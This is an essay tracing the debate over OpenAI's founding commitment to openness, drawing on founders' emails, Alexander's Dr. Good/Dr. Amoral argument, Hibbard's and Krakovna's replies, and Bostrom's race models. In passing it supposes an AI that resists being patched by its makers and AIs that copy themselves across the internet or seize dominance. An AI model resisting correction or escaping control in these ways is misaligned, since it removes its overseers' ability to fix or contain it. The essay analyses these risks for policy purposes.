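Neither the announcement nor the emails from May 2015 to September 2016 in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* mention Goertzel, Hibbard or Omohundro. In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Goertzel (2015), in a review of that book and related work also titled *Superintelligence*, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting it to a small set of government-approved researchers, which is nearly the opposite of giving it to everyone.

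Altman's follow-up post, reprinted with the first in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, also called for regulation. Governments would monitor companies' progress without making them disclose how their systems worked. Beyond a certain point, the law might require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, or to have a human approve each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to detect others under development but take no action against them. Altman was concerned here with what that first system would do, and he didn't propose having many such systems or publishing their code.

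Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of his posts, "especially" Dario Amodei, a researcher who later joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. He also thanked Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, who had debated the safety of AGI with Goertzel in 2012. This is the closest documented link between Altman and Goertzel's circle. Muehlhauser could have told Altman about the case for open AGI, but MIRI preferred closed development, and the posts don't include any of Goertzel's argument.

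The evidence about Musk's reading is weaker. A forum commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives* says that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015, but gives no source. Some of MIRI's vocabulary did reach OpenAI. Notes of later talks about the company's legal structure, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, record Sutskever suggesting a mission of reducing existential risk by "building friendly AGI". But the people who coined that term were arguing against openness by then, so his use of it isn't evidence of Goertzel's influence either.

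The lack of a citation to OpenCog is weak evidence that OpenAI's founders never discussed it. Company founders don't usually cite their sources, and the available emails are only those that lawyers and OpenAI chose to release. Much of the discussion took place over dinner. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls many dinners about AI in 2015, particularly that summer, including many with Musk. Someone could have mentioned OpenCog at any of them.

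Goertzel himself claimed no credit when he had good opportunities to. In The Multiverse According to Ben's *Transparent AGI* (2016), written three months after the launch, he said big companies couldn't buy OpenAI's backers, who were already rich, or OpenCog's people, who were "crazy / idealistic". He treated the two projects as separate efforts that might together start a movement. iCog Labs' *Transparent AI*, a petition he conceived with Hibbard and the MIT student Nick Baladis, likewise describes OpenAI as a recent arrival but not as a follower.

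OpenAI's announcement, the Levy interview and the 2015 emails contain none of Goertzel and Pitt's distinctive ideas, which OpenAI's founders would have been unlikely to think of for themselves. These include a community of AGIs with shared ethics, ways of translating between their minds, and a Global Brain that guides their values. The ideas that do overlap were already widespread, since programmers had trusted open source for decades and the belief that spreading power prevents tyranny is far older than computers. The emails also show that fear of Google was pushing the founders towards such ideas. The founders are therefore more likely to have reached them independently than to have borrowed them, although an unrecorded conversation could still have played a part.

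### Recruiting, and beating DeepMind

Openness also helped OpenAI hire. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and wrote that it mostly needed to appeal to the research community, or at least the part of it they wanted to hire. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, which he thought was the best way to become a leading institution. Musk wanted a version for the general public as well, but by 8 December he insisted that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

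OpenAI couldn't easily outbid its rivals for researchers. Its first offers were for $175,000 a year, plus a small share in the start-ups that Y Combinator backed. Brockman later told Musk that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, about $1.25 million a year. Musk and Altman admitted in drafts of the announcement that "the pay is low", but the published version said "the work is difficult" instead. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone massive counteroffers. He proposed raises of $100,000 to $200,000, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore rival offers.

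OpenAI could offer researchers the freedom to publish at no cost. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk and Altman that sharing everything was the right recruitment strategy for the time being, but that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

This doesn't mean the safety argument was insincere. Altman called the distributed future the safest in a private email, months before he had anyone to recruit. In April 2016, when a *New York Times* journalist wanted a comment, Musk wrote to an aide that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person. But these statements are about who should hold that power, and the case for publishing research rested much more on hiring.

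The founders were also less committed to publishing as a principle than outsiders supposed. In May 2016, according to techyes, Google's policy staff asked to speak to Brockman, apparently because they feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. Brockman told Musk he would reassure them. He wrote that it was fine for people to keep things proprietary and make money from them, and that OpenAI might earn revenue itself one day. He wasn't planning to tell Google that secrecy itself was dangerous, but he was talking about the AI products of 2016, which were a long way from AGI, so he could consistently have objected to a secret AGI.

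## "Should AI Be Open?" and the first replies

On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on Slate Star Codex. He opened with a parable set in 1920, in which some well-meaning elites fear that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They look for a bomb that nobody can monopolise, and find one that anyone can build from Model T car parts, but the slightest mistake in building it blows up a hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

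The scenario doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Musk and Altman had told Levy that good people's AIs would contain Dr. Evil, but Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. He wrote that if a villain could control the first superintelligence, that would be better than anyone had a right to expect.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander imagines a race between two developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, and he will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and just wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him a big enough lead to be careful.

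Publishing gives that lead away. Suppose Dr. Good discovers how to build a superintelligence, puts the principles online and begins five years of tests. Dr. Amoral downloads them, runs them on his supercomputer and skips the tests. However careful Dr. Good is, the least cautious person will be the first to use a published design.

This assumes the published principles are most of what Dr. Amoral lacks. If he also needs a skilled team and expensive hardware, downloading the principles saves him much less time.

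Alexander next turned to hard takeoff. His example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. In such a takeoff, he argued, giving everyone an AI would be pointless, because nobody would control the AIs soon after the first useful one appeared. The good majority's AIs would have no time to contain dangerous ones.

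He expected a jump because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He also thought that silly constraints, such as the width of the birth canal, limit human intelligence. A programmer who had reached cow-level intelligence might therefore reach human level just by simulating more neurons. Nuclear weapons are a weak example, since people built them with knowledge accumulated over many generations, and human brains had changed little since people first used spears.

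He also objected that asking who will "use" AI assumes that someone has solved the control problem. Google Maps still occasionally sends drivers towards a cliff, despite years of refinement and tens of millions of users. Google patches the program when that happens, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched, even if it understood that they had never intended its behavior. Developers would have to find such faults while the AI was still weak, but Dr. Amoral wouldn't wait for that.

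Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. There would then be many AIs of similar ability that people could adjust until they cooperated, and the main worry would be who owned them. His argument depends on two separate questions, so there are four cases:

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | OpenAI's plan makes sense | Alexander doesn't discuss this case |
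| **Hard takeoff** | Dr. Evil could overpower a government, so don't give him the research | Dr. Amoral's AI probably destroys humanity |

The empty case, where AIs are hard to get right but there is time to find their faults, matters because it is roughly the one Goertzel and Hibbard had in mind. Outside readers of the code could help most in this case. Dr. Amoral could still do damage, but people could respond before it was all done.

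Alexander's view of the odds is harder to determine because he revised his Slate Star Codex essay. The Future of Life Institute reposted it the day it appeared, and in that version he wrote that he thought we lived in a world of fast progress and difficult control. In the version now on his blog, he only asks what happens if we do. The question is easier to defend than the forecast, since even a modest chance of extinction could outweigh the benefits of openness.

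He thought those benefits were small. If a company with AI became even a quarter as powerful as the US government, the government would probably step in, as it did when it threatened to break up Microsoft. Only an AI that outgrew the government too fast for it to notice could escape this, and that would be a hard takeoff. Even the worst case, in which Google secretly takes over the world, did not worry him much, because he thought being ruled by Google's co-founder Larry Page would not be as bad as extinction. That comparison is fair, but he says little about how long such rule might last. America's nuclear monopoly, his example of a power advantage that did little lasting harm, ended when the Soviet Union got the bomb. An AGI's owner might be able to stop anyone else from building one, as Hibbard had warned in 2008.

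Alexander ended by guessing that the founders had acted in desperation because careless teams were already speeding up. He hoped they had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had privately proposed such a process to Musk four weeks earlier.

### "Yup"

The essay soon reached OpenAI through Demis Hassabis, the head of its rival DeepMind. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* redacts Hassabis's name, but it appears in the trial record reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

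Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman within six minutes. Sutskever began his reply by saying "the article" was about a hard takeoff. Hassabis's email contains only one link, so the article is Alexander's.

Sutskever restated the argument that if unsafe AI is easier to build than safe AI, and a hard takeoff follows, then OpenAI would, by open-sourcing everything, help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He offered no counter-argument and concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI "to start being less open" as it got closer to building AI, although sharing everything helped with recruitment for now. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, 59 minutes after Hassabis had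 written.

This gives "open" a different meaning from the one Altman had given Levy three weeks before. Under Sutskever's definition, OpenAI could keep its AGI to itself and still keep its promise to be open, as long as it used the AGI to cure diseases and shared the cures. But people who had only the cures would have no AI to contain a bad actor or OpenAI itself. Sharing the benefits spreads wealth and health but not necessarily power, which the founders had said they wanted to spread.

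The plan to close later also works worst in a hard takeoff, the scenario Sutskever was worried about, because it requires OpenAI to notice in time that AI is close. The warning might be a month, and Dr. Amoral would already have everything published up to then.

The thread is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew of Alexander's essay and that Sutskever took its central worry seriously. It doesn't show that the essay changed their plans, because Altman had been talking about holding some work back since June 2015. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email against Musk, but the passage in the body of its post leaves out both the hard takeoff and the remark about recruitment.

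### The petition, and Hibbard's defence

Outsiders did not know about this exchange when Hibbard, Goertzel and Baladis launched their petition for transparent AI in March 2016. Hruy Tsegaye and Mehari Geta Mamo built it at iCog Labs, a technology consultancy in Addis Ababa. iCog Labs asked people to sign if they agreed that open, transparent development was the best option for humanity "based on our current state of knowledge", a qualification that leaves signers free to change their minds.

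In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues argued that the public should know both what AI is used for and how it works. For example, a company might disclose that advertisers sponsor its chatbot's advice, and publish the chatbot's code. They argued that computer scientists around the world could then find and fix flaws in the code, as Linux's developers do, and that people in poor countries could adapt AI to local needs without waiting for a corporation to see a profit there. They also hoped that public knowledge of military uses would create pressure for treaties.

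They also worried that a group that feels it is falling behind in a race may expose the public to danger in order to catch up, and they wanted the public to know so that it could act. Alexander feared the same behaviour but drew the opposite conclusion. Publicity can slow a race only if the public can restrain the racers before a rival uses what they have published.

In *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked the campaign's discussion group on 15 March to spread the news. Viktoriya Krakovna, a sympathiser and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied with the first criticism. She objected that the petition combined transparency with open-sourcing. She thought transparency about how AI works and what it is for was very important, but that open-sourcing advanced AI would be dangerous, especially if the code was buggy or had no safeguards against bad actors.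 She pointed out that one of OpenAI's researchers had told an interviewer that the company was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer.

Hibbard posted a response the next day. Hibbard (2016), *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, has the same date and answers Alexander's essay directly. He argues that the first human-level AI will need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that the winning system in the race to build it will use them fairly efficiently. Neither the resources nor the efficiency is then likely to increase explosively. Intelligence also needs knowledge, and an AI can acquire it only so fast because it has to interact with the world to get it. He therefore thinks a hard takeoff is unlikely.

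He also argues from mammal brains. Their volumes vary by a factor of about ten thousand, but crossing the network of neurons still takes about 2.6 steps, because neurons in larger brains have more connections. If AI works similarly, ten times as many neurons would need more than ten times as many connections, so adding a zero to the program, as Alexander imagined, would be harder than it looks.

Hibbard admits that open source may help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but he expects governments to use AI to help detect secret projects by their large computers and their dealings with the world. He expects governments to shut these projects down because voters overwhelmingly oppose secret AI.

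I would not rely heavily on the efficiency argument, because the winner of a race only has to be more efficient than its rivals and could still be far from the best possible design. The detection argument is better, but detection stops only secret projects. Dr. Amoral could register his computers, publish his code and openly skip the safety tests. Someone would also have to stop projects run by foreign governments, which might not consult their voters.

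Hibbard then rejects the OpenAI founders' forecast that a slow takeoff will produce many AIs of roughly equal power. He thinks the hardware will be too expensive at first, and the early leaders will get further ahead because they can spend the money their intelligence earns on more intelligence. He expects a few large AIs to shape the world. He wants openness so that the public can supervise those AIs and the organisations that run them, and he doesn't expect rival AIs to provide that supervision.

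Hibbard most fears manipulation. Internet companies already give services away and charge clients who want to persuade the users, and a future AI could persuade them in ordinary conversation or through subtle peer pressure that it arranges. Alexander had trusted governments to pass "a complicated regulation" against exploitation. Hibbard replies that AI's complexity makes it ideal for regulatory capture, where an industry controls its regulator, unless an informed public is watching. His model for such a public is Volkswagen's customers, who were angry when they learned that the company had lied about its emissions software, which trade secrecy had protected from inspection.

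Finally, he asks how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. Alexander defined him as good, but a real laboratory will call itself Dr. Good whether or not it deserves the name, and outsiders who can't see its work have only its word to go on. Hibbard was happy for the Dr. Goods to get rich and famous as long as the world could check what they built.

Goertzel replied on 20 March on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, and conceded more. He accepted that any particular AGI might be safer with a chosen group than with everyone, depending on how good the group was and who else was around. If AGI turned out to need one simple trick that gave whoever knew it a large advantage, he saw a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided you trusted the people who had it. But he expected AGI to emerge from many different components over years of work. Staff would change jobs, secrets would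 leak, and a large community would improve the parts that no company cared about. He therefore thought the choice was between a worse AGI owned by a closed group and a better one owned by nobody. He did not measure how much better it would be, and he admitted that he had no decisive argument.

### Open in parts

Krakovna returned to the subject in August in *Clopen AI* (2016). She called both complete secrecy and complete openness really bad, and proposed deciding separately about each kind of information. She links to Alexander's essay and to "a response" whose author she doesn't name. The response is probably Hibbard's defence, since he had written it the day after she objected to the petition.

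Following Bostrom, she favours openness about strategic matters such as a developer's goals, forecasts and ethics board. For technical work, she would share papers and data more readily than code. Researchers need the papers, and it is hard to rebuild a working system from them because they don't fully convey the settings it depends on. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might copy itself across the internet. But researchers want recognition and need to replicate one another's results, so withholding all code would be impractical.

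Her most original suggestion is to publish the objective function, the part of the program that defines the system's goal, and keep the optimisation code secret. The public could then see an AI's goal without learning how to build the AI. For example, a reader could notice from the objective alone that a hospital's AI would score higher by deleting names from its waiting list.

Volkswagen's case shows how hard it is to confirm that the published objective is the one the machine is running, and Krakovna acknowledged that outsiders can't easily verify what a company shares. A trained system may also learn to pursue something other than the objective its designers wrote, and reading the objective won't reveal that. As a fallback, she proposed voluntary guidelines that the leading companies would draw up together, but she didn't mention releasing weights.

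### Competing with DeepMind

In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that OpenAI would be dangerous even without its openness. A laboratory with a large lead, as DeepMind had, can stop to check its work before doing something risky. If it has a close competitor, it may skip the checks for fear of losing the race, and the competitor, seeing it rush, will rush too. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it was alone. He thought OpenAI's publishing then helped more competitors appear, some of them perhaps less careful than either laboratory.

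He thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work had much to do with superintelligence. In that case OpenAI did harm by drawing money, talent and attention away from people working on the real problem. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever, more than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined.

OpenAI's emails support half of the argument about racing. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and asked for "a high sense of urgency", which shows that DeepMind's lead made OpenAI hurry. For Hoffman's argument to hold, OpenAI must have hurried DeepMind into taking less care, but he gives no example of this.

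His readers disputed the premise that DeepMind had the field to itself before OpenAI, pointing out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had serious AI groups. Hoffman conceded that he might have been misled about DeepMind's importance. Another reader thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race than OpenAI had, by alarming governments in Asia. Others said that OpenAI was by then open in name only, and that Sutskever and Brockman had both said they would withhold dangerous work. Hoffman called this "strategic ambiguity" and suggested disregarding promises that contradicted one another.

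### The assumptions that clash

Hoffman's and Alexander's arguments both depend on the leading laboratory using its lead for safety. As evidence that DeepMind would, Hoffman says it had put some resources into safety research, and he says the same of OpenAI. If Hibbard is right that nobody can tell which laboratory is good, secrecy might protect a careless laboratory's lead. But his doubt doesn't establish that openness is safer, because even less is known about the people who download the code than about the people who wrote it.

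The two defences of openness are harder to combine than they seem. Hibbard's answer to Dr. Amoral works only if human-level AI is so expensive to run that governments can find every project, while Altman's answer to Dr. Evil works only if it is cheap enough for ordinary people to have AIs that match his. If computing power is scarce, publishing the code doesn't give the good majority AIs they can run, and if it is plentiful, Dr. Amoral can hide. A defender could reply that a few public-spirited institutions might run the AIs on everyone's behalf, but then people would again have to trust a small group.

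Alexander has since given up part of his case. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026. Alexander responded the following month, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, that he was neutral. He said he had objected to OpenAI's original plan because he and others didn't yet know about scaling, and assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. Anyone who obtained those algorithms could have become a leading laboratory, he explained, whereas people who download a model today can use it but not improve on it. Hibbard had made a similar point about hardware in 2016. Alexander still doubts that open weights will last, because he expects criminals to use them for a serious attack and governments to ban them afterwards.

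## Bostrom's 2016 analysis of openness and the AI race

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published the technical report on openness that Krakovna drew on. He wrote that he knew of no academic work directly on the subject, though Hibbard's 2008 paper was mainly about it. The journal *Global Policy* printed a version in 2017.

Bostrom mentions OpenAI and quotes Musk's remark that everyone should have AI power, so he was at least partly responding to OpenAI's founders. He thanks Muehlhauser, Hassabis and two other founders of DeepMind, but none of OpenAI's founders. He cites nothing by Alexander, Goertzel or Hibbard. Like Alexander, he argues that openness makes a careful developer lose its lead, but he had co-written a model of AI races in 2013, so he didn't need Alexander's essay to get the idea.

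Bostrom finds three ways in which openness could affect the control problem and the political problem.

| Effect of openness | Control problem | Political problem | His assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances faster | Less time for safety work | Hard to predict | A weak effect |
| The race becomes closer | Harder to pause, or to accept a safer but slower system | A monopoly is less likely, but so is a singleton | Harmful on balance, if the aim is to avoid existential catastrophe |
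| More people engage with AI | More safety work, with less bias | People can plan better, and governments may find AI easier or harder to take over | Good for control, and probably good for politics |

Bostrom gives little weight to the possibility that openness speeds up AI progress, because he doubts that a little more openness would change the date of superintelligence by much. A law that forced everyone to publish might slow AI down by removing the profits that pay for research. He thinks a single laboratory that chooses to publish is more likely to speed AI up, because others can build on its work, and this would leave less time to solve the control problem. Safety researchers would share most of their work anyway, so extra openness mainly helps everyone else. On the other hand, almost 1% of the people alive die each year, and an earlier superintelligence might save many of them or prevent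 a nuclear war.

### Why a closer race is more dangerous

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it would shrink the leader's lead in the final stage before superintelligence. If all developers have the same algorithms, they will differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

Suppose a team has a fully working AI but needs six more months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. A team with a two-year lead can stop and do this work, but if the lead is only two months, a less careful rival will overtake it four months before the controls are ready. Having more rivals makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for them all to agree not to.

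This matters most if developers can only build the controls once the rest of the system exists. If they could finish the controls in advance, nobody would need to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more broadly that a race leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of ability.

A small lead also makes it harder to choose a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could use the slow version while looking for a better method. It might also use the time to arrange global coordination, perhaps by forming a singleton, so that nobody could ever launch the unsafe version.

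Like Alexander's argument, this one depends on the leader using its lead for safety. Bostrom remarks in a note that most groups will believe they are exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are.

### The 2013 race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already described the choice between speed and safety mathematically. Several teams race to build the first AI, and the model has four parts:

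- **Capability**, c, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety**, s, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- **The score**, c − s, decides the race. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
- **Enmity**, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At enmity 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

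If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, its equilibrium safety level is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. At that level, the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.2. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below 0.2, which gives it slightly less than a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1. If the leader chose safety of 0.6 instead, the second team would gain by overtaking, because winning with safety just under 0.4 would be worth almost 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

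If openness halves the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The risk rises because the smaller lead leaves less room for precautions, even though nobody has become more reckless by temperament.

Armstrong and his co-authors also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

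| Setting | Nobody's | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all three settings, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, but it knows that the cut would make its AI more dangerous if it did win. Two teams that learn they are almost level know that a small cut could decide the winner.

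In the last row, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, so more information isn't always worse. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it fears that its rival is stronger. When everyone's capabilities are public, a team with a comfortable lead knows that it has one.

The model separates two kinds of openness that people often confuse. Publishing code narrows the gap in capabilities between teams. This is like lowering μ, which raises the danger regardless of what the teams know. Announcing what a system can do changes only what rivals know, so its effect depends on how hostile they are and how much capability matters.

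### Who gains when everyone has the code

Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise AI, but he describes a case in which openness makes this more likely. In a footnote, he gives a small model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and a researcher finds each of them at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − exp(−r·y) of finding any given idea, while a team of n has a probability q = 1 − exp(−r·n·y). The team's chance of finding all k ideas is therefore (q/p)^k times the lone researcher's.

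At a rate of 0.001 ideas per researcher-year, a lone researcher has about a 1% chance of finding a given idea within ten years, and a team of 50 has about a 39% chance. If building an AI takes one idea, the team is about 40 times as likely to succeed. If it takes three, the lone researcher's chance is about one in a million and the team's is about 6%, so the team is about 62,000 times as likely to succeed.

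When development is closed, each group must find all three ideas itself. If others have published two of them, only one is left to find, and the team's advantage over a lone researcher falls from 62,000 to 40. In the closed case, a thousand lone researchers have about a 0.1% chance between them of finding all three, far below the team's 6%. In the open case, they outnumber the team twenty to one in the search for the last idea, so one of them will probably find it first.

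If computers are plentiful and only an idea is missing, openness helps what Bostrom calls a "guy in a garage", who might then have a superintelligence to himself. This outcome would conflict with the aim of OpenAI's founders, who wanted openness to prevent a few people from holding such power.

If computing power is scarce instead, having the idea isn't enough, and openness favours whoever owns the most machines. Bostrom saw some merit in this, because existing governments, elites and ordinary people would keep influence roughly in proportion to their present wealth and power, instead of losing it to one laboratory that got lucky. He didn't know which would be scarce. Alexander's later remarks about scaling suggest it was computing power.

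### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Musk and Altman had argued that having many AIs would restrain a bad one. Bostrom calls this line of thinking "quite problematic as an argument for openness".

Bostrom points out that having many AIs doesn't ensure that any of them are on humanity's side. Our ancestors competed fiercely with one another, but that didn't save the other human-like species that shared the planet with them.

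The AIs may also share a flaw in their controls if they are copies or slight modifications of one design. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories that can use the same code have less reason to write their own.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) connect this problem with the race in *AI Safety and Competition*. In their economic model, firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more alike. Firms in the model can also wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's experiment at no cost.

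AIs that are individually sound can still interact badly. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when very simple trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. Advanced AIs could plan and bargain with one another, so they might fail together in ways nobody has seen before.

A balance of power might also not last, because one AI or a coalition could make a breakthrough that lets it dominate the rest. Bostrom compares humans in such a world to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to survive by siding with whichever strong state would win.

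Bostrom tries to construct a version of the argument that works. In it, different developers give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition is strong enough to seize control, and the AIs compete for human customers as companies do. But companies operate under states that enforce the law, and he doubts that the arrangement would last without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs. He adds that if having many AIs did help, it might be better for one developer to build them all and keep them evenly matched, though he concedes that AIs from one developer could be more alike and so more likely to fail in the same way.

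His objection about offence and defence applies even if every AI obeys its owner. Suppose it becomes cheap to design a microbe that devastates the environment, but remains extremely expensive to protect against it. If each owner of the technology has a 1% chance of releasing the microbe in a given year, by accident or on purpose, the chance of a release that year is about 10% with ten owners and about 63% with a hundred. Altman's answer to Dr. Evil fails in this case because having ninety-nine good people among the hundred owners makes no difference.

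Bostrom argues that a world of many independent powers relies on attack never becoming easier than defense, whatever technology superintelligent AIs might invent. He doesn't claim that attack will become easier. He also worries that rival owners would keep copying digital workers until competition drove down the workers' welfare, and that no single country could stop this because the work would move elsewhere.

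For these reasons Bostrom thinks losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. A singleton can be democratic, but he says little here about how the world would get a democratic one, and an all-powerful government that went wrong would have no rival to correct it.

### What openness could do for safety

Bostrom's case for outside scrutiny is more careful than Hibbard's or Goertzel's. He notes that secrecy stops outsiders from making an AI either safer or more powerful, but suggests that openness helps safety more. Developers can more easily deceive themselves about their system's safety than about its abilities, because a weak system soon fails at its tasks, while a dangerous one may look fine for a long time. Outsiders have less reason to share the developers' optimism.

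Outsiders may also have better motives. Everyone benefits from safety, so charities and public-spirited researchers have a reason to work on it, whereas a company's staff have more to gain personally from making its AI powerful. Bostrom admits that some outsiders would prefer to work on the AI's abilities, which may be more fun and a better way to show off. An unusually conscientious team could also lose its focus by letting less careful people in.

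Outsiders may not keep this access in a close race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes public debate about the dangers harder. If so, openness that makes the race closer could eventually lead to less openness.

Bostrom also counts the lower risk of monopoly as a benefit, especially for people who care most about those alive today. A future civilisation could have such vast resources that a small share would be nearly as good for a person as a large one, and far better than none. Such people might accept a closer race in exchange for a better chance of getting a share.

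The last benefit is goodwill. If openness now commits developers to sharing advanced AI later, they have less to fear from losing the race, which lowers enmity in the 2013 model. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. But if openness also halves the lead, safety drops back to 0.4. In this model, openness increases the danger only if it shrinks leads proportionally more than it reduces enmity.

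A developer could try to gain goodwill without making the race closer by promising to share its profits while keeping its code secret. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to such a promise. Sutskever's definition of "open" is consistent with this approach. The difficulty is getting rivals to believe the promise.

### Which kinds of openness Bostrom favours

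Bostrom doesn't conclude that openness is good or bad overall, and he calls his analysis "tentative and preliminary". In the near term, he writes, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". For the long term, his answer depends on what a developer is open about:

- He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.
- He finds openness about values, goals and governance "generally welcome", because it helps projects with widely shared aims and builds trust.
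- He expects mixed effects from openness about capabilities and forecasts. Society can prepare better, but the race may get worse.
- He fears that openness about science and source code will tighten the race near the end, which is his main worry. It may do little harm now if advanced AI is far off, since others would learn the same things by then anyway.

Bostrom recommends letting outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. Hibbard wanted something close to this from openness, but he also wanted the code published.

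Bostrom points out that a policy of openness can't be a credible commitment to share if the laboratory can reverse it. This is a problem for starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had proposed in January 2016, even though the advice on timing might seem to support that plan. OpenAI couldn't fully keep its freedom to close while also using openness to fully reassure its rivals. Bostrom adds in a note that opening up later may be easier than closing later, which would be a reason to start closed.

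### Criticisms and later models

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider this assumption too strong in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), because research involves luck. In their model, the better performer wins only with some probability, and the race's "decisiveness" is how much a small lead changes that probability. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety barely improves a team's chance of winning, so teams do little of it.

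This changes the result about information. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At that threshold, a team that is 0.2 ahead after accounting for its precautions wins about 77% of the time. They compare this with the atomic bomb. Physicists published major findings on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed remote, and American scientists began to conceal theirs around 1940, when it started to look achievable.

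A larger lead isn't always safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a weaker state avoids a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker one isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and his co-authors report from earlier work that when hostility is high, a larger gap means more risk. A state far behind a bitter enemy may gamble because it has little to lose.

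Later work supports Bostrom's worry about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. This is because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning and could still be destroyed by a catastrophe the others cause.

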